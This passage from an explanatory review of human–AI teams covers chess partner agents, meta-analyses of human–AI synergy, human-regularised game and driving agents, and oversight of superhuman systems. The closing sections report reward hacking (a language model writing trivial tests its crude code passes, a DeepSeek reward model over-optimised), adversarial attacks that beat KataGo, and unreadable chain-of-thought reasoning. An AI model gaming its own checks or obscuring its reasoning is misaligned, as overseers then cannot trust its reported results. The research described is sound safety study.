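The ordinary-chess scores for the expector and attuned agents belong to their tag-team versions.

All three agents' teams beat Leela's team in both games, although Leela easily beat the agents in ordinary chess. The contrast was sharpest for the tree agent, which scored almost nothing when it played Leela alone but was the best brain. Being weak and similar to the partner is not enough to explain these results, because a second copy of Maia did badly as the senior partner.

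The researchers also used Leela to estimate how much each move reduced the mover's chance of winning. In the expector's tag-team games, the expector lost 1.37 percentage points per move and Leela lost 1.16. But the expector's junior lost 3.37 points per move, while Leela's junior, an identical model, lost 4.21. The expector's own moves were therefore 0.21 points worse than Leela's on average, but its junior's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's junior.

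### Helping the partner or tricking the opponent

A senior can widen the gap between the juniors by *helping* its partner play better or by *tricking* the opposing junior into a mistake. To measure tricking, Hamade and colleagues compared how the opposing junior played immediately after a senior's move and after a junior's move. It lost 1.38 points more after the expector's moves than after a junior's. The difference was 0.54 points for the tree agent and 0.25 for the attuned agent, and there was no such effect for Leela.

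They measured helping in a similar way, on the junior's next turn after the opponents had replied. When Leela made the reply, the expector's junior lost 1.88 points less if the expector, rather than a junior, had made their team's previous move. The benefit fell to 0.61 points when the opposing junior replied, perhaps because the expector had concentrated on setting a trap for it. The tree agent also helped its partner, but the attuned agent helped no more than Leela did.

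The tree and attuned agents also had longer-term effects. Their juniors outplayed the opposing junior even when no senior had moved during the previous two turns. These agents apparently steered the game towards positions that suited their own side's junior. The expector, which looks only two turns ahead, had no such long-term benefit.

To separate the two strategies, the researchers built one version of the expector that could only trick the opposing weak player and another that could only help its own partner. The tricking version scored 62.5 per cent against Leela's team and the helping version 57 per cent. Much of the full agent's success therefore came from exploiting the opposing weak player. A doctor or an engineer working with an AI system usually has no opponent to trick, so 57 per cent is probably the better guide to how much an agent gains by adapting to its partner.

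Hand and brain gives even more reason for caution, because it shows that a team can win more games without the weaker partner making better decisions. The tree agent was the best brain, but its instructions made its own hand play slightly worse, by about 0.2 points per move, than Maia would have played unaided. It made up for this by leading the opponents into larger mistakes. When its choice of piece changed the hand's move to the one it wanted, the other team's next move lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 after similar corrections by Leela.

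Still, a strong brain is useful. With Leela as its brain, Maia had a 60–40 advantage over an unguided copy of itself, and replacing Leela with the tree agent gave a further advantage of the same size.

### A different partner

These agents had unusually accurate information about their partner, because the expector and tree agents contained the same Maia model they played with. Hamade and colleagues tested what happened when this information was wrong.

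The researchers first replaced both juniors with Maia 1900, which imitates better players. Agents designed for Maia 1100 had mixed results. The expector still won the tag-team game with 53 per cent, but the tree agent fell to 41.5 per cent, and the attuned agent scored only 37.5 per cent in hand and brain. Every agent designed for Maia 1900 beat Leela's team when paired with Maia 1100. The researchers suspect that agents designed for weak players take risks to set traps, which backfire when a better player sees through them. If a partner's skill is uncertain, overestimating it may be safer.

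The junior partner's style mattered as well as its skill. A weakened version of Stockfish played about as well as Maia 1100 but made very different moves. When this Stockfish was the junior partner, the expector and attuned agents designed for Maia both scored only 44 per cent. An agent that has practised with a weakened engine may therefore be poorly prepared for a person of the same strength.

The study's closest substitute for real people was a set of 23 models, each adjusted to imitate one Lichess player. The expector simulated each partner using the general Maia model nearest to that player's rating. It clearly outscored Leela's team with 18 of the 23, but its median score was 53.3 per cent, far below the 66.5 per cent it achieved with a partner it could simulate exactly.

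None of the partners was a person, and the researchers left testing with people for later work. People would probably be harder to predict than models of them, which could eliminate a three-point advantage. But people can also learn what a partner tends to do, as the Overcooked players did, and this might increase the advantage again.

### When the weaker partner is optional

In the tag-team game, the coin forces the junior partner to take part. Each of Maia's moves lost about two points more than each of the expector's, so their team would presumably have done better without Maia. Skill-compatibility helps a team make the best of a weaker partner, but it isn't a reason to include one.

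Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate two standards for judging a team. *Augmentation* means that the team does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that it does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If P stands for performance,

augmentation = P(team) − P(person)

synergy = P(team) − max[P(person), P(AI)]

Suppose a person gets 60 per cent of cases right, an AI system gets 80 per cent and the two together get 75 per cent. Augmentation, the gain over the person alone, is +15 points, and synergy, the gain over the better of the two alone, is −5. A company that compares only assisted and unassisted employees would call this a success, although the AI would do better alone. Augmentation can still be the right standard when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation.

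Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed each result as *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. Average augmentation was 0.64, a fairly large gain. Average synergy was −0.23, so the teams generally did worse than the better partner alone.

The result depended heavily on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, synergy averaged +0.46. When the AI outperformed people, it averaged −0.54. Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast:

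| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at the task overrule the AI in the wrong cases.

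Arithmetic supports this explanation. On a question with two possible answers, overruling the AI helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half the cases the person overrules. The four-point loss on hotel reviews could have arisen, for example, if people overruled the AI in 20 per cent of cases and it was right in 60 per cent of those.

The requirement becomes harder to meet as the AI improves. Suppose a system answers 990 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. A reviewer catches eight of its ten errors and wrongly overrules only 2 per cent of its correct answers, or about 20. Even this accurate reviewer lowers the total from 990 to about 978. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) describe such a person as an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve a decision and many to spoil it. But the calculation treats all errors as equally serious.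 If each of the eight errors would have killed someone and the 20 new ones only wasted time, the reviewer would be well worth having.

### Human–engine teams in chess

Chess once seemed to show that a person could improve even a very strong machine. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov wondered what would happen if people and computers played as partners. He recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) that the idea was to combine the best of both and reach the highest level of chess ever played. In June 1998 he and Veselin Topalov, each using an engine, drew a match 3–3 in León, Spain. In this format, a player typically thinks of a plan and uses the engine to check it for blunders.

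A 2005 online "freestyle" chess tournament let people and computers compete in any combination. The blog post *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes an essay in which Kasparov says that human–machine teams dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs using three computers at once. Kasparov says their skill at directing the machines outweighed the grandmasters' better understanding of chess and other teams' faster hardware.

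This looks like real synergy, because the winning team beat both stronger players and stronger computers. But it was a single tournament, and engines have become much stronger since. At the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament in 2017, an engine came first and the best human–engine team came third. That is also only one event, but it fits the overruling arithmetic, since a person can add little once the engine finds nearly everything they would find.

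The person may now contribute through skills other than playing chess. Krakowski's team found that engines had made traditional chess ability obsolete as a competitive advantage. Ciancarini and Pareschi interpret this as evidence that other human skills became important instead, including choosing, configuring and tuning the engines. Someone might therefore strengthen a team before the game but weaken it every time they override a move. Recent chess research provides little evidence about how large such contributions are. Of the 84 studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi reviewed, only seven evaluated synergy or a similar kind of complementarity, and none of the studies involving language models did.

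### Learning when to trust the machine

The poor average in the 2024 analysis may partly reflect how researchers test people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind that analysis. A typical study gave people one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had almost no way to learn when the AI was reliable.

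Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. Synergy averaged +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers: +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. An explanation may make wrong advice more convincing to people who never find out it was wrong.

The evidence is tentative. The +0.30 figure comes from 24 results and is statistically compatible with no synergy, and none of the studies randomly assigned who received feedback. Berger and colleagues could follow individual learning in only three studies, in which participants learned to agree with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals to learn from. Such learning would bring a team closer to the AI's level, but people who only learn to defer can't take the team above it.

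### Generative AI and the division of work

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis did not generate text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) therefore repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. By 26 October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53 and synergy −0.35, much the same pattern as in the 2024 analysis.

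AI agents did nearly all the work of finding papers and extracting their results. The researchers themselves checked a small sample of 30 papers at each stage. A more important limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 results, less than a tenth, came with a measurement of the AI working alone. The conclusion about synergy rests on those results. Most experiments on generative AI can't show whether the person improved the outcome, because nobody measured how well the AI did alone.

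The 2024 analysis had given some hope for creative work. Synergy averaged −0.27 when people chose between set options and +0.19 when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The positive figure came from only 34 results and was not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that a person could supply the idea while the AI filled in routine parts.

Dividing the work this way would avoid many of the bad overrulings, because the person and the AI would no longer answer the same question. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work had higher augmentation and synergy. But the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways, so the finding is a reason to run experiments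 but not yet to recommend dividing the work.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes that research teams decide who has proved more competent at each task, when to accept the AI's advice automatically, when to resolve a disagreement with a physical experiment, and when people and AI should form their judgements separately before discussing them. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a statistical method combines independent judgements. Such a method can give the person's opinion a small weight where the AI is usually better, which is hard for someone to do when deciding case by case whether to overrule the AI. If the AI's lead keeps growing, that weight may shrink almost to zero, unless the person knows something about the case that the AI does not.

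## Building strong systems that stay close to human behaviour

Developers can build human behaviour into how a system chooses its actions, rather than bringing in human judgement only after it has answered. Pure imitation picks each action as often as people do, however good or bad it is, while pure optimisation picks the action with the highest value, even if no person would consider it. *Human-regularised* methods lie between these extremes, rewarding performance and penalising departure from a model of human behaviour. This keeps the agent's own moves near the human range, whereas agents built for weaker partners predict human moves but may play strangely themselves.

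### Imitating people more accurately

Maia-2 replaces the separate Maia networks of 2020 with one that takes both players' ratings as input, so a user can change the level of play without switching models. Another system, Allie, predicts the next move from the sequence of earlier moves, much as a language model predicts the next word. Carlson explains that Allie also predicts how long the player will think, and that one version searches further when the predicted time is long. Maia-3, the model of human play presented in *Chessformer*, handles each of the 64 squares separately and learns which squares affect one another in a given position.

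*Chessformer* compares these models on 884,049 positions from fast games on Lichess:

| Model | Parameters | Human moves matched |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (version nearest the player's rating) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

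Accuracy has risen by 5.5 percentage points since the first Maia. Much of this gain may come from adding earlier moves or positions to the input. Allie and Maia-3 use them, while the versions of Maia and Maia-2 in the table don't, and in the 2020 experiments such information raised accuracy by about three points. Even GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model, matched 53.7 per cent of human moves when given the earlier moves.

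Other researchers have modelled individual players. Carlson reports that adjusting Maia to one person's games raises accuracy by four or five points, but takes at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the unadjusted model is often better. A later method, Maia4All, starts from models of similar players and needs only about 20 games.

Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, tested whether models of individual players also reproduce what happens when those players meet. He modelled eight elite chess players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against players outside the group. He then had each pair of models play 10,000 games and compared these with 1,609 real games among the eight players. One method of personalising the models mainly improved the match in wins, draws and losses, while another mainly improved the match in openings. With the second method, the openings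 matched most closely when each model was assigned to the player it was built to imitate, out of all 40,320 possible assignments. The models had evidently learned something specific to each player, although opening choice is probably one of the easier habits to capture.

### How a strong model plays like a beginner

When Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it might fail to register what is happening on the board, or register it and choose a bad move anyway. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network to find out which. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but finds the best move at higher ones, then changed only the rating for each position.

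For each of 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, the researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from the network's internal activations whether the concept is present. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy typically varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings, so the activations still contained information about the threat when the model blundered.

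Jiao and colleagues then retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which converts internal activations into a move. At settings below 1200, the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. A last layer trained only on activations from the highest setting still reached 80.0 per cent at the low settings. A layer trained on one concept did not help with positions that depended on others, so the new layer had not simply learned to play better chess in general. In a separate test, amplifying internal features linked to the relevant concept raised the share to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when random features were amplified.

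Maia-2 therefore seems to imitate beginners by making less use of information it still has. A real beginner may not have noticed the threat, so a simulated pupil who makes realistic mistakes can be a poor guide to what real pupils know. The evidence covers only positions that Maia-2 solves at a higher skill setting, and concepts that can be identified from the current board, not long-term plans. Jiao and colleagues have not shown that language models imitate less skilled people in the same way.

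### Weighing human habit against value

Suppose an imitation model gives each action *a* a human probability π_h(a), and a value estimate Q(a) gives its expected result. A human-regularised policy π maximises

Σ π(a) × Q(a) − λ × Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / π_h(a))

The first sum is the expected result. The second is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the policy matches human behaviour exactly and grows as the policy departs further from it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human behaviour.

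At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total. Each action must therefore add to the total at the same rate, which means that

Q(a) − λ × log(π(a) / π_h(a)) − λ

has the same value for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π_h(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability is thus its human probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its value.

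For example, a player might have three possible moves. Move A is worth 0.60, but people play it with probability 0.001. Move B is worth 0.55, and people play it with probability 0.70. Move C is worth 0.40, and people play it with probability 0.299.

| λ | A | B | C | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (pure imitation) | 0.1% | 70.0% | 29.9% | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 91.1% | 8.7% | 0.537 |
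| 0.02 | 1.7% | 98.3% | under 0.1% | 0.551 |
| 0.0076 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.575 |
| 0.005 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0% | 0.598 |
| Zero (pure optimisation) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.600 |

A and B are equally likely when exp(0.05/λ) = 700, which gives a λ of about 0.0076. As λ falls towards that point, the policy first stops playing C, the common human mistake, and plays B almost every time. Nearly half of the possible improvement comes before A, the strange move, becomes at all common. A moderate penalty can therefore make a player stronger while keeping its moves recognisably human.

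Hanna used the same rule to keep his models from playing too weakly for grandmasters. He multiplied a move's human probability by exp(−2), or about 0.14, for each pawn of value it lost according to Stockfish, which corresponds to a λ of half a pawn.

### Search with a human anchor

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the idea to chess and Go by changing the constant c that scales the exploration bonus in an AlphaZero-style search. If the policy comes from a network that imitates people, a large c keeps the search close to human play, and a small c makes it favour the moves it estimates to be best. This search uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so the exponential formula doesn't describe it exactly, but the trade-off is the same.

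The researchers ran 50 simulations per move. For players rated 1900, Maia alone matched 53.2 per cent of moves. Search raised this to 54.3 per cent with c at 2, but lowered it to 52.4 per cent with c at 0.5. For players rated 1100, search added at most 0.2 percentage points. In professional Go, search raised the match rate from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent. These gains in resemblance are small, but in both games the versions with search won more than 85 per cent of their games against the same networks without it.

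Search made Maia less accurate in the 2020 study. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the use of an ordinary engine's settings, which gave too little weight to how likely people were to play each move. Their version also addresses a known weakness of imitation. The strongest 2020 Maia plays hundreds of Elo points below the people it copies. Jacob and colleagues did not test their version against people, so we don't know how well it matches human players' strength.

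Carlson's Matilda uses Stockfish's analysis to adjust Maia-3's predictions, and learns from human games how much weight to give Stockfish's evaluations. Stockfish evaluates only the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks highest. For players rated below 2800, the adjustment reduced the average surprisal of the moves people played by less than 1 per cent compared with Maia-3 alone. The reduction was 4.3 per cent for players rated 2800–2900 and 21.9 per cent for those above 3000. Stockfish's analysis helped most when Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw that the person avoided.

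Search didn't help a similar model for Go predict strong amateurs' moves, but it gave a gain of about 2 per cent for professionals. The gain appeared both in games from 2025 and in games from 2014–15, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so it can't come only from players memorising programs' moves. Taking account of a move's value therefore makes a model of the best players more human-like. But Carlson's preprint is about predicting moves, and its figures don't show how strongly Matilda would play.

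### Diplomacy

Staying close to human play can help a program win at *Diplomacy*, though it isn't necessary for winning at chess or Go. In *Diplomacy*, seven players compete for a majority of the 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they all reveal their orders simultaneously. A unit can support another player's attack, and a player who gets no help rarely succeeds. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

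Jacob and colleagues built a program that considers up to 30 likely sets of orders for each of the seven players and uses the penalty from the last formula to assign each set a probability. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human orders as accurately as the imitation network it started from and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that network. With the penalty reduced to λ = 0.001, it scored about 5 per cent more than search with no penalty and also predicted human orders better.

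*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the penalty during self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, models other players as differing in how closely they follow human habit, drawing a different λ for each when predicting their orders. It then chooses its own orders with a very low λ of 0.0001, except on the first turn. It therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from others while mostly playing for its own best result.

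They tested two versions, called High and Low after the lowest λ used in training, in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The table ranks the 43 participants with at least five games by ratings that account for the strength of their opponents. Seven equally strong players would each average 14.3 per cent.

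| Participant | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 50 |
| Highest-ranked person | 2 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 50 |

DORA learned by self-play without human data. The same approach had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, but here DORA scored slightly below average. BRBot learned to do as well as possible against a model that imitates people.

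The standard errors are three or four percentage points for the agents and six for the highest-ranked person. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. Three expert players also judged the games without knowing which player was which. Each chose a Diplodocus agent as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

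Learning human habits can raise an agent's score because the value of a move depends on what other people do next. Suppose an attack is worth 0.40 if a neighbour supports it and 0.10 otherwise, while a safe move is worth 0.25. An agent that has only played copies of itself might expect support 90 per cent of the time and value the attack at 0.37. If real neighbours miss the signal and help only 20 per cent of the time, the attack is worth 0.16 and the safe move is better. An accurate model of people therefore corrects the agent's estimates of what moves are worth, as well as making its style of play more human. A neighbour can also recognise an offer of support more easily when the agent's moves follow human habits.

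Starting from human data is not enough to get this benefit. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another agent that started from imitation and then learned by self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play. It drifted away and scored 15 per cent in games among a mixed group of programs, barely more than DORA's 13 per cent, while the Diplodocus agents scored 28 and 29 per cent. Trusting the imitation model too much is also a problem, because imitation models blunder more than people do, and an agent like BRBot may learn to rely on mistakes that people won't make.

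### Driving with and without human data

Self-play can also teach a car the wrong driving conventions. The car may pass others more closely than people can tolerate, because all the cars it trained with reacted the same way it does.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated cars to reach a destination, with a small penalty for departing from an imitation model. The imitation model had learned from just 30 minutes of recorded driving. The trained cars reached their goals 93 per cent of the time and collided 3 per cent of the time, but only on the training scenes and with copies of the same agent driving every car. A harder test put one trained car into 10,000 new scenes in which the other vehicles replayed recorded human journeys:

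| Training | Reached goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.0% | 19.1% | 14.4% |
| Self-play only | 67.4% | 7.0% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human penalty | 76.3% | 9.3% | 14.7% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions compared with self-play alone, although cars left the road slightly more often.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used far more self-play, equivalent to about 63 years of driving, and also penalised crashes and leaving the road. They varied the amount of human data and again tested single cars among replayed human traffic. A car succeeded if it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

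| Human data | Success | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| 52 days, mainly imitation | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, but the cars left the road more than twice as often, so the success rate barely changed. Cornelisse and colleagues emphasise the collisions, which are the better measure of coordination with other drivers. But self-play alone already succeeded in nearly 97 per cent of scenes, so the human data mostly shifted failures from collisions to leaving the road.

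An earlier system, GIGAFLOW, learned cautious and natural-looking driving by self-play, without any human recordings. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, its developers had to tune nine reward terms and randomise parts of the simulation. Without recordings, people had to write their expectations of good driving into the reward. Neither of the two penalty studies tested cars among live drivers. Replayed traffic can't brake for an unusual manoeuvre, so it sometimes runs into the tested car from behind.

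### What resemblance costs

In two-player contests, departing from the best move usually weakens play. Jacob and colleagues prove that in such games their method falls short of an equilibrium by at most an amount proportional to λ. In the three-move example, setting λ to 0.1 lowers the value of each decision by 0.063 compared with always playing A.

*Chessformer* argues, more optimistically, that human compatibility and performance need not conflict. The network design used for Maia-3 also added more than 100 Elo points to Leela, which then beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament. But Maia-3 was trained on human games, while Leela's network was trained on games Leela had played against itself. The results therefore show that one design can serve both purposes, but they don't show that a single player can be as strong as Leela and as human as Maia-3.

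A human-regularised system can also inherit human errors. At λ = 0.1, the policy in the example still plays the poor move C nearly 9 per cent of the time. Training can remove errors that the reward penalises. In the 2024 driving study, replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road more than 12 per cent of the time, partly because the recordings were noisy, while the regularised agents left the road only 2 to 4 per cent of the time in the training scenes. But training can't correct a habit that the reward doesn't measure. If the reward doesn't include following distance, the agent will pick up whatever distance the recorded drivers kept, even if it was unsafe.

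Developers also have to decide which people a system should resemble. Maia-3's developers sampled their training games so that all skill levels counted equally, although most Lichess players are near the middle. Both driving studies copied only the car that carried the sensors, because its movements were recorded most accurately, but that car belonged to an autonomous-vehicle company and may not drive like the traffic around it. For Matilda, between 76 and 98 per cent of the data Carlson first collected from players rated above 3000 came from declared bots or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. He removed these accounts, which would otherwise have made up most of the training data for a model of elite human play.

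A model trained on clean human data can still behave unlike any real person. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia models can outplay the people they imitate when they always choose the most likely move, because different players make different mistakes and averaging removes those mistakes.

The penalty most strongly discourages the unusual moves that make a superhuman system worth studying. Suppose a person would play a move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, as with move 37. A human-regularised policy will choose it as often as a move that 30 per cent of players would make only if its value is higher by λ × log 3,000, or about 8λ. That is an extra 8 percentage points of winning chance at λ = 0.01, and 80 at λ = 0.1. If the penalty also applies during training, the system will seldom try such moves and may never learn how good they are. A student looking for new ideas therefore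 needs a system trained without the penalty, even if a regularised one would be a better partner.

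## Overseeing decisions that the overseer could not have made

A human-regularised system stays close to what people do, so it seldom finds anything they have missed. A hospital or company that wants better decisions than its own experts can make will need someone to approve decisions they could not have made themselves.

Overseers who can't judge a step themselves have to judge it by its results. From a high score alone, they can't tell whether an unfamiliar strategy is a discovery or exploits a fault in the metric. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) doubt that people will always notice when this question arises, let alone answer it correctly.

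Suppose training tries 1,000 unfamiliar strategies, of which ten are real improvements, ten exploit a fault in the metric and 980 simply fail. The score eliminates the 980, and any strategy that remains has an even chance of being good. Demanding a higher score helps only if real improvements score better than exploits, and exploits often score higher. Developers usually respond to reward hacking by changing the reward once they notice bad behaviour, but this also requires someone who can tell exploits from real improvements.

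### Two cases of reward hacking

Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to solve programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should give. Another language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote the program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed.

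With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, such as ones that all had the same answer. A crude program could pass them. The measured reward rose, but the programs did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start so that training would have something to improve.

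The second case comes from the training of a widely used model, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek trained a reward model to score answers for helpfulness, using preferences from another of its language models. When DeepSeek trained on this score for too long, the reward kept rising while performance on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps. For mathematics and coding, it used fixed rules, such as comparing the final answer with the known one.

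In both cases, the developers could see the problem because they had a second, more trustworthy measure. Overseers of a system that does what no person can do may not have such a measure.

### A blind spot in a superhuman Go program

Overseers might instead rely on a system's record. If it has outperformed experts for years, they may reasonably expect its next decision to be sound. Research on KataGo, the Go program that rated move 37 highly, shows that this expectation can be mistaken even when the metric is faultless.

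In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program purely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. They first trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

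The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

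Another adversary, trained against the protected version, found a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary won 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any person. At ten million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

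The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by exploiting a particular mistake that people would not make, so its wins are better evidence of inhuman errors than KataGo's failures in endgame tests. They also show that ranking players on one scale can be misleading, since amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

People can exploit the weakness without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have used the same method to beat several more leading programs.

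Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. A good record is weak evidence about situations that rarely occur in it. If a position that makes the system lose arises in one ordinary game out of 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that a trial of 1,000 games will not include it. But an opponent who knows about the position can create it in every game.

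### How well the defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions in which the ring attack was under way as the starting point for 0.08 per cent of its training games. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 per cent of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations per move, using a variation of the same attack.

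*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own programme of training on such positions, which had continued to grow. The second alternated for nine rounds between training a new adversary to attack KataGo and training KataGo to beat it. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

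| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Unnecessary gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
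| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row won only 4 per cent of games when the defender's search rose to 4,096 simulations. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But each defence mostly protected against attacks already used against it. A person sees the new rings as slight variations and can defend against all of them in much the same way, while the program seems to have learned each variation separately.

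Go should be an easy place to solve such a problem, because the rules never change, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the defender is far stronger than any person. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. They think training on many more attacks may still produce a full defence, since defending against any fixed attack takes little compute.

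### Reasoning that is hard to read

A Go program gives an overseer only moves and numbers, but a language model can also write out its reasoning before it answers. This text, called a *chain of thought*, might reveal a bad reason for an action before the results are known. This works only if people can read the text, and training on results alone does not reward keeping it readable.

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, rewarding it only for correct answers and the required format. The company left the reasoning unconstrained because it thought human patterns of reasoning might limit the model. R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, above the average human competitor. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

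For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the intended language / all words

DeepSeek rewarded its model for the proportion of words in its chain of thought that were in the language of the question, so a chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 would score 0.9 on an English question. DeepSeek found that this reward slightly reduced performance, mainly on coding, and accepted the loss because people prefer text they can read. The reward doesn't measure whether the text makes sense, so 1,000 words of English nonsense would get the maximum score.

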